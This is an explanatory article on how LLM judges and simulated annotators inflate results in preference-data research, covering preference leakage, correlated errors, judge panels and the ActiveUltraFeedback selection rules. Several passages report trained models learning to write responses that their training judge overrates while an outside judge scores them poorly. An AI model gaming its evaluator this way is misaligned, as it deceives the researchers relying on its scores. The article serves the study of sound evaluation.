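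Dietz doubts that combining several judges, hiding labels or varying the prompts is a lasting solution, because developers can build the same safeguards into their systems. She prefers to collect fresh human judgements on current systems in every evaluation cycle. Developers can train a system on old human judgements, and it may learn those assessors' quirks, but they can't build in an assessor's future reaction to a new result.

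### How far does this apply to preference data?

Each part of the search experiment has a rough counterpart in a test of a preference-data method.

| Search evaluation | Preference-data experiment |
|---|---|
| Query and passage | Prompt and response |
| UMBRELA's grades, used to sort results | Simulated annotator's labels, used to select pairs or train a model |
| UMBRELA's grades, used to score systems | Language-model judge |
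| TREC assessors | Human evaluators |
| NDCG | Win rate |
| Ranking of search systems | Ranking of preference-data methods |

Best-of-n sampling comes closest to succeeding only against its own simulator if the simulated annotator both picks the best response and evaluates the result. Filtering is a less obvious case. Suppose a method discards every training pair on which GPT-4 disagrees with the human label. Some of those labels were careless mistakes, and removing them may produce a model that people like better. Others recorded real human preferences that differ from GPT-4's. If GPT-4 also determines the win rate, removing either kind is likely to raise it, and the researcher can't tell how much of the gain came from each. A filter that removed only the careless mistakes would be better for people but could get a lower win rate.

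The analogy is weaker when training comes between the labels and the evaluation. UMBRELA's re-ranking passed on all of its errors, including random ones, because the evaluator used the same grades for the same passages. A language model trained on preference pairs faces new prompts at evaluation, so it can only carry over errors that form a learnable pattern, such as favoring long answers. This should make the inflation smaller than in Clarke and Dietz's experiment, so researchers can't use that experiment to estimate how many points to subtract from a simulated win rate.

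Training also creates a risk that re-ranking doesn't, because a language model can learn to write new responses that the judge overrates, like the invented history of Berlin in AlpacaFarm. UMBRELA could only reorder passages that a search system had already found, so at worst it could promote a poor one. This difference may explain why sorting by UMBRELA's grades improved search systems by human standards, while PPO on AlpacaFarm's noisy simulated labels brought no detectable gain with people. A circular test may therefore not even get the direction of an effect right.

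Soboroff's ceiling also applies less strictly. His proof requires an answer key, whereas a judge that compares two responses can prefer one it couldn't have written. A model's win rate can therefore keep rising as the model improves, as long as the judge can detect the improvement. The judge's ability to recognise differences limits this most where responses are better in ways it can't check, such as a correct claim about a source it hasn't read.

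Significance tests have almost the same problem here, because with enough prompts, a difference that exists only in the simulated judge's preferences becomes significant. Simulated evaluations are cheap, so researchers can use thousands of prompts and obtain very small standard errors. Suppose people have no preference between two models, but the judge gives them win rates of 51% and 50% against the same reference. With 805 prompts, this difference is well within the noise. With 50,000, it is more than three standard errors, even if the two models' results are independent.

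## Does using a different model as the judge solve the problem?

Using a different model to judge than to label solves only part of the problem. It avoids one bias, because judges favour models trained on their own output or a closely related model's. But models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes, and changing the judge doesn't remove those.

### How much do judges favour their own students?

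Preference leakage is a judge's bias towards models trained on data from the judge itself or a related model. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term and tested for the bias using GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and LLaMA-3.3-70B both to write training data and to judge. Each model wrote responses to the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers then fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B separately on each set of responses, producing two "students" per data source. They started from the pre-trained versions because the chat versions might already have learned from other models' output. The judges compared the students in pairs on AlpacaEval 2.0 and on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions.

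Let WR(i, j) be the win rate that judge j gives to the student of model i, and let AVG(i, j) be the average of WR(i, i) and WR(i, j). The leakage score for models i and j is

½ × [(WR(i, i) − AVG(i, j)) / AVG(i, j) + (WR(j, j) − AVG(j, i)) / AVG(j, i)]

On AlpacaEval, changing the judge changed which student won. GPT-4o gave its own Mistral student a win rate of 55.1% against Gemini's student, while Gemini gave GPT-4o's student only 36.8%. GPT-4o's figure is 19.9% above the average of the two, 45.95%. Gemini gave its own student 63.2% and GPT-4o gave that student 44.9%, so Gemini's figure is 16.9% above their average. The leakage score is the mean of 19.9% and 16.9%, or 18.4%. When the students are about equally good, the score is roughly the number of percentage points by which the win rate moves when the judge changes.

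The table gives average scores over the two benchmarks, including pairs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Li and colleagues added later.

| Data sources and judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| LLaMA-3.3 and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini and Claude | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
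| LLaMA-3.3 and Claude | −3.5% | 0.9% |

GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.3 show almost no leakage, but this doesn't prove that they are unbiased, because the score compares judges with each other rather than with people. Two judges get a score near zero if neither favours its own student, but also if both have the same bias. In the second case, a researcher who replaced GPT-4o with LLaMA-3.3 would keep the inflation and think it was gone. When three annotators compared answers to 100 of the AlpacaEval questions, their judgments showed that Gemini favoured its students most, followed by GPT-4o and then LLaMA-3.3. LLaMA-3.3 may therefore be a less biased judge, though that doesn't explain why GPT-4o's bias doesn't show up in this pair's score.

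Smaller student models generally showed more leakage, which is unfortunate for academic groups that test their methods on small models. Leakage was lowest on mathematics questions and higher on more subjective ones, such as writing.

### How closely related do the models have to be?

Li and colleagues repeated the GPT-4o and Gemini comparison with Mistral students while varying the relation between data source and judge.

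| Relation between data source and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Data source had learned from the judge's output, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Data source had learned from the judge's output, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Different series of one family, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

In the two inheritance conditions, a Mistral model was trained on responses from GPT-4o or Gemini and then generated the training data for a new Mistral model. The model that supplied the original responses still favoured the new model almost as much as one trained directly on its responses. A researcher who labels with an open model and judges with GPT-4o may therefore have the same problem if the open model was trained on GPT-4o's output. Developers rarely disclose enough to rule this out.

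The 2.8% figure for different series probably understates the effect of model family, because GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro were also weaker judges. A judge that often picks at random moves every win rate towards 50%, which lowers the leakage score.

Judges favour their own model family even when the candidates haven't trained on the judges' data. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had judges from four open model families compare responses from the same four families, with no judge rating its own text. On average, a family's responses received 6.7 points more support from the judge in that family than from the other three judges.

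A judge's bias towards its own model family can be hidden when that family's responses are weak. The Yi judge gave Yi's responses a support of 0.497, while the other judges gave them only 0.421. Comparing the Yi judge's scores across families would miss this favouritism, because that judge gave other families' responses about 0.501. Awuni and colleagues therefore compare different judges on the same candidate, as the leakage score also does.

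Not every test finds a bias. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on dental-hygiene coaching written by Claude Sonnet 5. None of their five judges met the criterion for favouring its own model family or the source of the training data. The criterion required a clear statistical difference on only 200 test scenarios, so the test could have missed a modest bias.

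### What if the model supplies only the labels?

A simulated annotator usually chooses between responses it didn't write, so Li and colleagues' most relevant experiment is the one where GPT-4o and Gemini supplied only preference labels. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B on human-written examples, then trained it with direct preference optimisation on pairs labelled by one of the two models. The leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% when the models wrote the training text.

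It makes sense that labels leak less than written responses, because a label conveys only which of two existing responses the model preferred, while a written response shows the student the model's tone, layout and phrasing. *QUBRIC* (2026) found something similar in reinforcement learning, where a model judge scored responses against written criteria. Models trained with three different judges got comparable results when Claude Sonnet 4.6 evaluated them. One of the judges was also a Claude Sonnet model, so having a related evaluator gave it no obvious advantage. That judge did reward longer responses, which led the model trained with it to hit the length limit more often.

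The 5.2% is an imprecise estimate. It is the average of 7.7% on Arena-Hard and 2.7% on AlpacaEval, and rewording the judges' prompt moved one of the main Arena-Hard scores from 28.7% to 38.7%. The score would also be low if the preference training had changed the two students only slightly, because the judges would then have little to disagree about.

A five-point difference between judges, even if exactly right, is as large as the improvement many new filters could realistically produce. The leakage score also leaves out every error that GPT-4o and Gemini share. For example, if both overrated long answers equally, the score could be zero while both students had inflated win rates against an outside reference model.

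AlpacaFarm shows how large that kind of inflation can be. Its simulated annotators supplied only labels, yet PPO gained ten points in simulation and nothing detectable with people. The result for direct preference optimisation is therefore good evidence that labels pass on little of a model's *individual* taste, but almost no evidence about tastes that models share. It also doesn't cover methods in which the simulated annotator writes some of the responses as well as labelling them, which are closer to the 23.6% case.

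### Why does leakage happen, and can it be corrected?

Judges don't seem to recognise their own students' responses. When Li and colleagues asked three judges whether a response came from their own student, they were right 41% to 53% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. But BERT, a small and much older language model, was trained to identify which of three students had written a response and was right 82.4% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. The training data evidently left patterns in the students' writing that influence the judges, even though the judges can't identify them.

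Some of the marks are superficial. Li and colleagues had another model, Qwen-3-8B, rewrite the answers to remove their original style, format or wording, one at a time. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% without the style, 9.8% without the format and 11.2% without the wording. For LLaMA-3.3 and Gemini, the largest drop was smaller, from 18.8% to 14.5%. These categories overlap somewhat, since any rewriting by Qwen probably gives both students' answers some of Qwen's own style.

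Judges may prefer responses from their own model family partly because the text is more familiar to them. Awuni and colleagues found that judges gave the actual next word piece a typical probability of about 50% in text from their own family and 25% in other text. Accounting for this difference reduced the estimated family preference by 61%, although predictable text may also differ in other ways that judges like.

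To test corrections, Li and colleagues collected human-labelled pairs involving GPT-4 and models trained on its output. They measured error bias, which is how often the judge picks the favoured model's response when people preferred the other, minus how often it makes the opposite mistake. If the judge wrongly sides with the favoured model on 30 of 100 pairs and wrongly against it on 12 of 100, the error bias is 18 points.

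| Correction | Error bias |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Telling the judge to be impartial | 18.3 |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing | 18.7 |
| One overall adjustment from held-out data | 20.7 |
| Adjustment from similar held-out cases | 7.3 |

Instructing the judge to be impartial didn't help, as you'd expect if the judge can't identify which response its bias affects. The only large improvement came from estimating the bias on similar held-out cases and subtracting it. That still left 7.3 points of bias, and a researcher would need suitable held-out cases for each new kind of comparison.

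*Play Favorites* (2025) estimates such biases with a regression. It predicts the judge's score from a human reference score, with one term for the judge's own responses and another for responses from models in its family. The human scores are necessary because models in the judge's family may get high scores for giving better answers.

### Do unrelated models make different mistakes?

Models often make the same mistakes even when they come from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random guessing among the wrong options would give 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with an expected 13%.

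Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, but so did more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for company. Choosing models from different companies also doesn't guarantee different errors. A Google model and one from Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

Judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judges mark 39 models' written answers as right or wrong without an answer key. They measured similarity between models with a statistic that works like kappa but bases chance agreement on the models' accuracies.

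Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable, even when they came from different developers. If this continues, it will get harder to find an independent judge.

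These studies used questions with correct answers. Hossain and colleagues instead tested preference pairs and found that the errors of leading models from different companies were about as correlated (0.42) as those of Google's Gemini models (0.40). GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91–93% of pairs, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

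Some of this correlation could come from mistakes in the reference labels, because three good judges will all be counted as wrong on a pair whose label is wrong. If 3% of the labels were wrong and the judges' real errors were independent, judges with a measured error rate of 8% would have an error correlation of roughly 0.3, which is a large part of the measured 0.56 but not all of it.

The LLMBar benchmark gives clearer evidence of one shared bias. In its adversarial section, the response that looks better on the surface is worse. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 open judges from 21 families on these pairs and found an average accuracy of 45.6%, with 72% of the judges below chance. The same judges had a median accuracy of 89% on easy pairs. This shows that judges from many families fail in the same direction when appearance and quality conflict, though the adversarial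 pairs are deliberately unrepresentative, so the figure doesn't estimate how often judges fail in ordinary use. A preference-data method can create such conflicts by training a model to write impressive-looking answers.

Choosing a judge from another family reduces the correlation a little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If the models have error rates p₁ and p₂ on false claims and their errors have correlation ρ, this happens with probability

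p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Gorbett and colleagues measured average error correlations of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 between them, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activations. If two models are each wrong on 20% of false claims, these correlations imply that both will be wrong on 9.8% and 8.2% of the claims, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. The actual rates of joint error were 9.8% within families and 8.9% between them. A second type of classifier gave 8.4% and 8.9%, so changing family made no consistent difference. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%. A researcher would therefore do better to measure the joint error rate of a particular pair than to rely on the models coming from different makers.

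### Would a panel of judges help?

If one judge is biased, it seems natural to average several. However, a panel mainly reduces errors that its members don't share.

The usual way to measure this is the effective number of judges. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each judge classified the logical relation between pairs of sentences. The reference answer was the majority of 100 human labels, so mistakes in the reference are less of a concern. The average correlation between judges was 0.391, which made the nine equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.6 independent ones. On preference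 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, the nine were equivalent to 2.0.

Human errors are correlated too, because some items are hard for everyone. By the same measure, ten simulated draws from the human labels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the items in the main test, almost the same as the best single judge's 71.8%, and on the other three datasets the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. (Nobody could have known which judge was best without the human labels.)

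A panel of judges may not reduce the inflation in a circular test at all. Suppose each judge's errors have correlation r with the simulated annotator's. Averaging the judges' scores cancels some of their separate errors but leaves the part they share with the annotator unchanged, so the inflation factor is still 1 + rs². In the earlier best-of-16 example, averaging nine judges would give the same inflated gain as using one, but with less random variation, so the wrong answer would look more certain.

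The judges' correlation with the annotator therefore matters more than their number. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones. If GPT-5.6 supplied the labels and small open models judged, the inflation at s = 1 would be around 7%, or somewhat more because weaker judges make larger errors. Six leading models were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and adding five small open models raised this to 3.8.

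But the small judges were right on only 66% of the RewardBench pairs. The mixed panel's majority was right on 91.5%, slightly less than the 93.3% for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 together. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel did better (71.3% against 68.0%). Checking for circularity may need a different panel than maximizing accuracy.

Weighting the judges by reliability doesn't solve the problem when the weights come from the judges' own votes. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) extends the Bradley-Terry formula by multiplying each score difference by a number that measures how sharply a judge distinguishes good models from bad ones. The method estimates these numbers together with the models' scores, and it improved agreement with human preferences. But as Xu and colleagues note,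 the number measures how sharply a judge separates models relative to the ranking the method infers, not whether the judge is correct. If most of the panel overrates long answers, the inferred ranking will favor models that write them, and a judge without this bias can look unreliable.

Shared errors also affect filters that keep only the training pairs on which several judges agree. In Kohli's main test, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong on the same item. On the adversarial LLMBar pairs, a panel could do worse than one judge, because if nine judges were each right 45.6% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right only 39% of the time.

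Hossain and colleagues also warn against counting every vote as a separate observation in a significance test. Ten judges who compare the same 100 pairs produce 1,000 votes, but only 100 independent pairs. In one set of simulated comparisons, the difference was significant in 79% of samples when the test pooled all the votes, but in 52% when it treated each pair as one observation.

### What can a second judge establish?

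A second judge is most useful when it disagrees with the first. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers trained models with reward from small Qwen3-1.7B judges. All the models eventually scored very highly with the judge used to train them. But when gpt-oss-120b, a much larger OpenAI model, scored them, the models trained with non-reasoning judges fell to very low scores, and even those trained with reasoning judges got worse as training continued. Rescoring saved outputs with another model takes little compute, and here it exposed a serious failure.

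Agreement between judges is harder to interpret. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) rescored its models with GPT-4.1 instead of DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The new method still came first on all four benchmarks, beating a much larger fixed-rubric supervisor by 3.4 to 13.0 points, and the paper calls the gains robust to the choice of judge. Biases specific to DeepSeek are therefore unlikely to have produced the result, but the two judges would also agree if both overrated the same kind of answer.

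Adding even a few human labels makes agreement between judges more informative. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) measured an improvement of 0.069 with judges from the original model family and 0.129 with Claude Opus 4.8 on the same 12 tasks. One author also labelled 48 claims and their citations without seeing the judges' decisions. Both judges matched the author on 80% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, but the original judge was too lenient in seven of its nine errors. With so few tasks and one human rater, this check is stronger evidence for the direction of the improvement than for its size.

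*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compared a panel of four model judges directly with human raters. The majority of the model judges preferred the trained model to its starting point on 63.3% of prompts and the starting model on 13.3%, with ties on the rest. The human majority preferred the trained model on 50.7% and the starting model on 8.7%. The trained model led by 50 percentage points with the model judges and 42 with people. The human raters were not experts and the sample was small, but in this case the model judges favored the same model as people did and overstated its lead by about a fifth.

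## What do simulated tests show about choosing which responses to compare?

Some labels teach a model more than others, so researchers have looked for ways to choose which responses an annotator should compare, which they call active selection. In the main simulated test, the most successful rules paired a response that was probably very good with one that was probably very bad. Models trained on these pairs beat models trained on random pairs, even on benchmarks that don't use a language model as judge. But the experiment doesn't show that the rules would save as many human labels as model labels.

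### How does ActiveUltraFeedback collect preference pairs?

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, built a system for collecting preference pairs and tested nine selection rules in it. The system handles 64 prompts at a time and repeats five steps:

1. Thirty open models, with between 0.5 billion and 671 billion parameters, each write a response to every prompt.
2. An ensemble of 20 small neural networks predicts each response's reward. The average of their predictions is the estimate, and their standard deviation measures its uncertainty.
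3. A selection rule picks two of the 30 responses.
4. A language model acting as annotator labels one of the two as better.
5. The ensemble trains on the labels collected so far, and the next batch begins.

The selection rules differ in how they use the estimates. Let r be a response's predicted reward, u its uncertainty and k a constant, which was 1 or 2 in the experiments. The plausible range for the reward runs from low = r − ku to high = r + ku. Putting the most favourable values into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the highest plausible probability that A beats B:

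P_high(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(high(A) − low(B)))

The lowest plausible probability, P_low, uses low(A) − high(B) instead.

DeltaUCB, one of the two new rules, picks the pair with the largest P_high. In practice, it compares the response with the highest upper limit to the one with the lowest lower limit. The other new rule, double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS), draws a random value from each response's range and takes the response with the highest value, then draws new values and takes the response with the lowest.

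Three older rules come from research on "duelling bandits", where the aim is usually to find the best option through comparisons. Double Thompson sampling (DTS) makes the same random draws as DRTS but picks the response with the highest value both times, redrawing until it has two different responses. MaxMinLCB picks the response whose lowest P_low against any rival is highest, then pairs it with the rival that gives that lowest value. InfoMax picks the pair with the largest difference between P_high and P_low, regardless of the responses' quality.

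Suppose the ensemble makes these predictions for four responses, with k = 1:

| Response | Predicted reward | Uncertainty | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 to 2.2 |
| B | 1.8 | 0.3 | 1.5 to 2.1 |
| C | −1.0 | 0.5 | −1.5 to −0.5 |
| D | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 to 1.5 |

DeltaUCB compares A with C, and DRTS compares either A or B with C. DTS and MaxMinLCB compare A with B, the two best responses. InfoMax compares C with D, because the outcome of that comparison is the most uncertain.

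The remaining four rules don't use the ensemble. One picks two responses at random. The UltraFeedback rule, named after an existing dataset, has the annotator score four random responses and pairs the best with one of the other three. MaxMin has the annotator score all 30 responses and pairs the best with the worst. DeltaQwen uses no annotator. It always pairs the responses of two Qwen 3 models, with 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, and treats the larger model's response as the better one.

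### How well did the rules do?

Melikidze and colleagues used each rule to build a dataset from about 60,000 prompts, then trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on it with direct preference optimisation. They tested the resulting models on school mathematics (GSM8K), instructions that a program can check (IFEval), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges open-ended answers. They also trained a separate reward model on each dataset and tested it on RewardBench 2.

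The table gives gains over the starting model, on a scale where 1 is a perfect score. The column without AlpacaEval 2 is recalculated from the other three benchmarks.

| Rule | GSM8K | IFEval | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of four | Without AlpacaEval 2 | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaQwen | +0.055 | +0.047 | +0.130 | +0.316 | +0.137 | +0.077 | +0.100 |
| DRTS | +0.055 | +0.050 | +0.143 | +0.259 | +0.127 | +0.083 | +0.312 |
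| DeltaUCB | +0.040 | +0.025 | +0.137 | +0.281 | +0.120 | +0.067 | +0.339 |
| MaxMin | +0.022 | −0.016 | +0.150 | +0.289 | +0.111 | +0.052 | +0.318 |
| Random | +0.024 | +0.028 | +0.056 | +0.077 | +0.046 | +0.036 | +0.278 |
| UltraFeedback | +0.037 | −0.001 | +0.039 | +0.072 | +0.036 | +0.025 | +0.287 |
| DTS | +0.011 | +0.034 | +0.013 | +0.037 | +0.023 | +0.019 | +0.224 |
| InfoMax | +0.011 | +0.019 | +0.018 | +0.020 | +0.016 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
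| MaxMinLCB | +0.015 | +0.017 | +0.006 | +0.027 | +0.016 | +0.013 | +0.230 |

The duelling-bandit rules produced worse data for fine-tuning than random selection did. DTS and MaxMinLCB found good responses, as intended, but paired them with other good responses. Melikidze and colleagues conclude that a model learns more from a clear contrast between responses.

Their best-known claim is that models fine-tuned on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs selected by DRTS or DeltaUCB beat models fine-tuned on 60,000 pairs selected at random, by the UltraFeedback rule or by the duelling-bandit rules. Reward models benefited much less. They needed about 40,000 pairs, only a third fewer than the complete original dataset, to match one trained on all of it.

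### Does the lead survive without a language-model judge?

AlpacaEval 2 has the most influence on the average because its gains are much larger than those on the other benchmarks. It is also the benchmark most vulnerable to circularity, since its judge and the model that supplied the labels may share preferences, such as a preference for long answers.

Melikidze and colleagues attribute DeltaQwen's lead in the full average mostly to AlpacaEval 2. Without that benchmark, DRTS scores +0.083 and DeltaQwen +0.077, but the gap is smaller than the 0.008 they treat as significant, so the two are effectively tied.

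DRTS's lead over random selection shrinks from 0.081 to 0.047. Most of the remaining lead comes from TruthfulQA, so it matters how that benchmark was scored. TruthfulQA has a multiple-choice version with fixed answers and a version where the model writes answers that a second model can grade. Melikidze and colleagues don't specify which they used. But in five training runs with the same seed, the TruthfulQA score had a standard deviation of 0.000, while the scores on all the other benchmarks varied. This suggests they used the multiple-choice version, because small differences between runs would normally change some written answers. With TruthfulQA removed as well, DRTS still leads random selection, 0.053 to 0.026.

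The main table probably overstates DRTS's gain somewhat. When the researchers repeated the selection with five seeds, its average gain across the four benchmarks was +0.114 rather than +0.127. Those results imply a gain of about +0.070 without AlpacaEval 2, which is slightly below DeltaQwen but still well above random selection. One possible reason for the drop is that the researchers tried 12 ensemble settings for each active rule and kept the one with the best benchmark results, which could have been partly due to luck.

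The lead over random selection also holds on other prompts, though it varies. These averages again leave out AlpacaEval 2:

| Source of prompts | Random | DRTS | DeltaQwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | +0.036 | +0.083 | +0.077 |
| Skywork | +0.024 | +0.059 | +0.071 |
| UltraFeedback and Skywork | +0.043 | +0.059 | +0.066 |
| Tulu 3 | +0.055 | +0.075 | +0.069 |

(The Tulu 3 figure for DRTS uses a TruthfulQA gain of +0.118 from the online repository for *ActiveUltraFeedback*. The paper prints +0.012, which doesn't fit its own average.)

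The results also depend on the training algorithm. With SimPO, an alternative to direct preference optimisation, random selection gained 0.166 on all four benchmarks, while DRTS and the UltraFeedback rule both gained 0.181. That difference is no larger than the standard deviation of 0.015 between SimPO runs. DRTS reached its best results with fewer pairs, but a simple rule did as well with the full dataset.

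So DRTS has a real advantage when labels are scarce, but a language-model judge makes it look larger than it is. The recalculated average, however, leaves out the only benchmark with open-ended answers. People usually have preferences about answers of that kind, and a model that gets more school mathematics right isn't necessarily one they prefer to talk to.

### Who supplied the labels?

The annotator was Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large open model from Alibaba. It rated each response from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following. For each quality, the researchers averaged the five possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each, so a 70% chance of a 5 and a 30% chance of a 4 counted as 4.7. They labeled the response with the higher average over the four qualities as the preferred one.

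Melikidze and colleagues used a simulated annotator "not to fully replace human preference judgments, but to enable controlled large-scale comparisons". The comparisons were well controlled because every rule chose from the same responses and the same annotator labelled them all. Using a model as the annotator also made the study practical, because the researchers could have it score every response in advance and then look up the scores as each rule made its selections.

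They chose this annotator mainly for its benchmark results. It scored 0.744 on RewardBench 2, compared with 0.731 for a smaller Qwen model and 0.706 for Llama-3.3-70B. A specialised reward model from Skywork scored 0.839, but in early experiments, models fine-tuned on its labels performed much worse. As in AlpacaFarm, the more accurate annotator wasn't more useful, but the researchers judged usefulness by the trained models' performance rather than by how closely the labels resembled human ones.

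The one part of the validation that involved people compared the annotator's choices with human judgements. They agreed 62.7% of the time, slightly below the 66% for a single human rater in AlpacaFarm. The datasets differ, so the comparison is rough, and neither figure shows whether the annotator's errors were correlated with those of the AlpacaEval 2 judge.

The annotator was also one of the 30 models that wrote the responses, and seven of the others were Qwen models too. Any preference for its own family's writing would have affected the labels. The ensemble's 20 networks also used the internal features of a reward model built on a small Qwen model. Those features may predict Qwen's judgements better than they predict people's. If so, the active rules would find informative pairs less reliably with human annotators.

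### Would people save as many labels?

The number of human labels needed to match a given number of model labels can depend on the selection rule, because people choose less consistently when two responses are close in quality. Qwen's labels had little of this inconsistency. Qwen gave finely graded scores without random sampling, so it could separate a response that scored 4.71 from one that scored 4.70, and would probably make the same choice every time.

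The selection rules produced pairs of responses with very different gaps in Qwen's scores. The table gives the average gap for each rule and an illustrative calculation of how often a person would agree with Qwen's choice. The calculation applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the average gap and assumes that one point on Qwen's scale equals one unit of human reward.

| Rule | Preferred response | Rejected response | Gap | Human agreement at that gap |
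|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRTS | 4.75 | 1.97 | 2.78 | 94% |
| DeltaQwen | 4.55 | 2.92 | 1.63 | 84% |
| Random | 4.52 | 3.56 | 0.96 | 72% |
| DTS | 4.86 | 4.58 | 0.27 | 57% |

If a person picks the better response with probability p, the useful signal in a label is multiplied by 2p − 1, so recovering the same signal takes roughly 1/(2p − 1)² times as many labels. That is about 1.3 times as many for DRTS and 5 times as many for random selection. A sixfold reduction in labels with a noise-free annotator would then become a reduction of more than twentyfold with people. The exact figure is unreliable because the relation between Qwen's scale and human reward is a guess. But if people make fewer errors as the reward gap between responses widens, human noise should favour DRTS.

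By the same arithmetic, a rule that selects close pairs can need fewer labels than random selection when the annotator makes no mistakes, but more when people do the labeling. Suppose the rule needs half as many with an error-free annotator. If people are right on 60% of its pairs and 70% of random ones, each of its labels carries half the signal of a label on a random pair, so the rule needs four times as many labels to compensate. It would then need twice as many human labels as random selection.

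We have a more basic reason to doubt that we can learn much about human labels from the one-sixth figure. DeltaQwen used no labels, yet it did about as well as DRTS on the three benchmarks without a language-model judge. Evidently, a model can improve on these benchmarks just by learning to write more like a large model and less like a tiny one. The annotator's opinion then hardly matters, so replacing Qwen with people might change little.

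Another of the researchers' experiments supports this, showing that the benefit of DRTS depended on having some poor responses to reject. When DRTS could choose responses only from the 15 largest models, the average gain excluding AlpacaEval 2 was only +0.002. With the five largest and five smallest models, it was +0.070, about the same as the +0.069 with all 30 models in that experiment.

Labels matter more when the aim is to learn what people prefer between two decent responses. DeltaQwen's reward model gained only 0.100 on RewardBench 2, compared with 0.278 for the one trained on randomly selected pairs. The active rules' advantage is also less certain for reward models. In the repeated runs, the reward models for DRTS and DeltaUCB gained 0.277 and 0.282 on average, about the same as random selection's single result. Those runs may have used settings optimized for fine-tuning rather than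 for reward models, so they don't prove that the advantage was luck. Still, the evidence is too weak for a team collecting human labels for a reward model to count on needing only a sixth as many.

An accurate estimate would also include the cost of tuning. Each setting of an active rule can select different pairs, so testing 12 settings with people could require many more labels than the final dataset contains. In the simulation, the researchers already had all the scores, so testing another setting required no new labels. A later team could reuse their settings, but settings tuned to Qwen's consistent labels may not work as well with human labels.

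### When are close comparisons better?

Statistical theory can favour the opposite choice, comparing responses of similar quality. In *PILAF*, Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) analysed which pairs would best improve a model if raters followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. They found that the information in a label is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the rater prefers the first response. This is 0.25 when the responses are equally good and 0.045 when their rewards differ by 3. Other things being equal, the equally good pair is more than five times as informative, because the rater's choice on the unequal pair is nearly certain in advance.

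The information from a comparison also depends on how differently the two responses would change the model. Two almost identical responses provide almost none. PILAF is therefore designed to produce responses that are close in quality but would change the model in different ways.

Half the time, the method samples both responses from the current model. Otherwise, it samples one from a version pushed slightly further from the starting model and the other from a version pulled slightly back towards it. To choose each token, the first version uses 1.1 times the current model's scores minus 0.1 times the starting model's. The second uses 0.9 times the current model's scores plus 0.1 times the starting model's. The method needs about 50% more computation than ordinary sampling but no extra labels.

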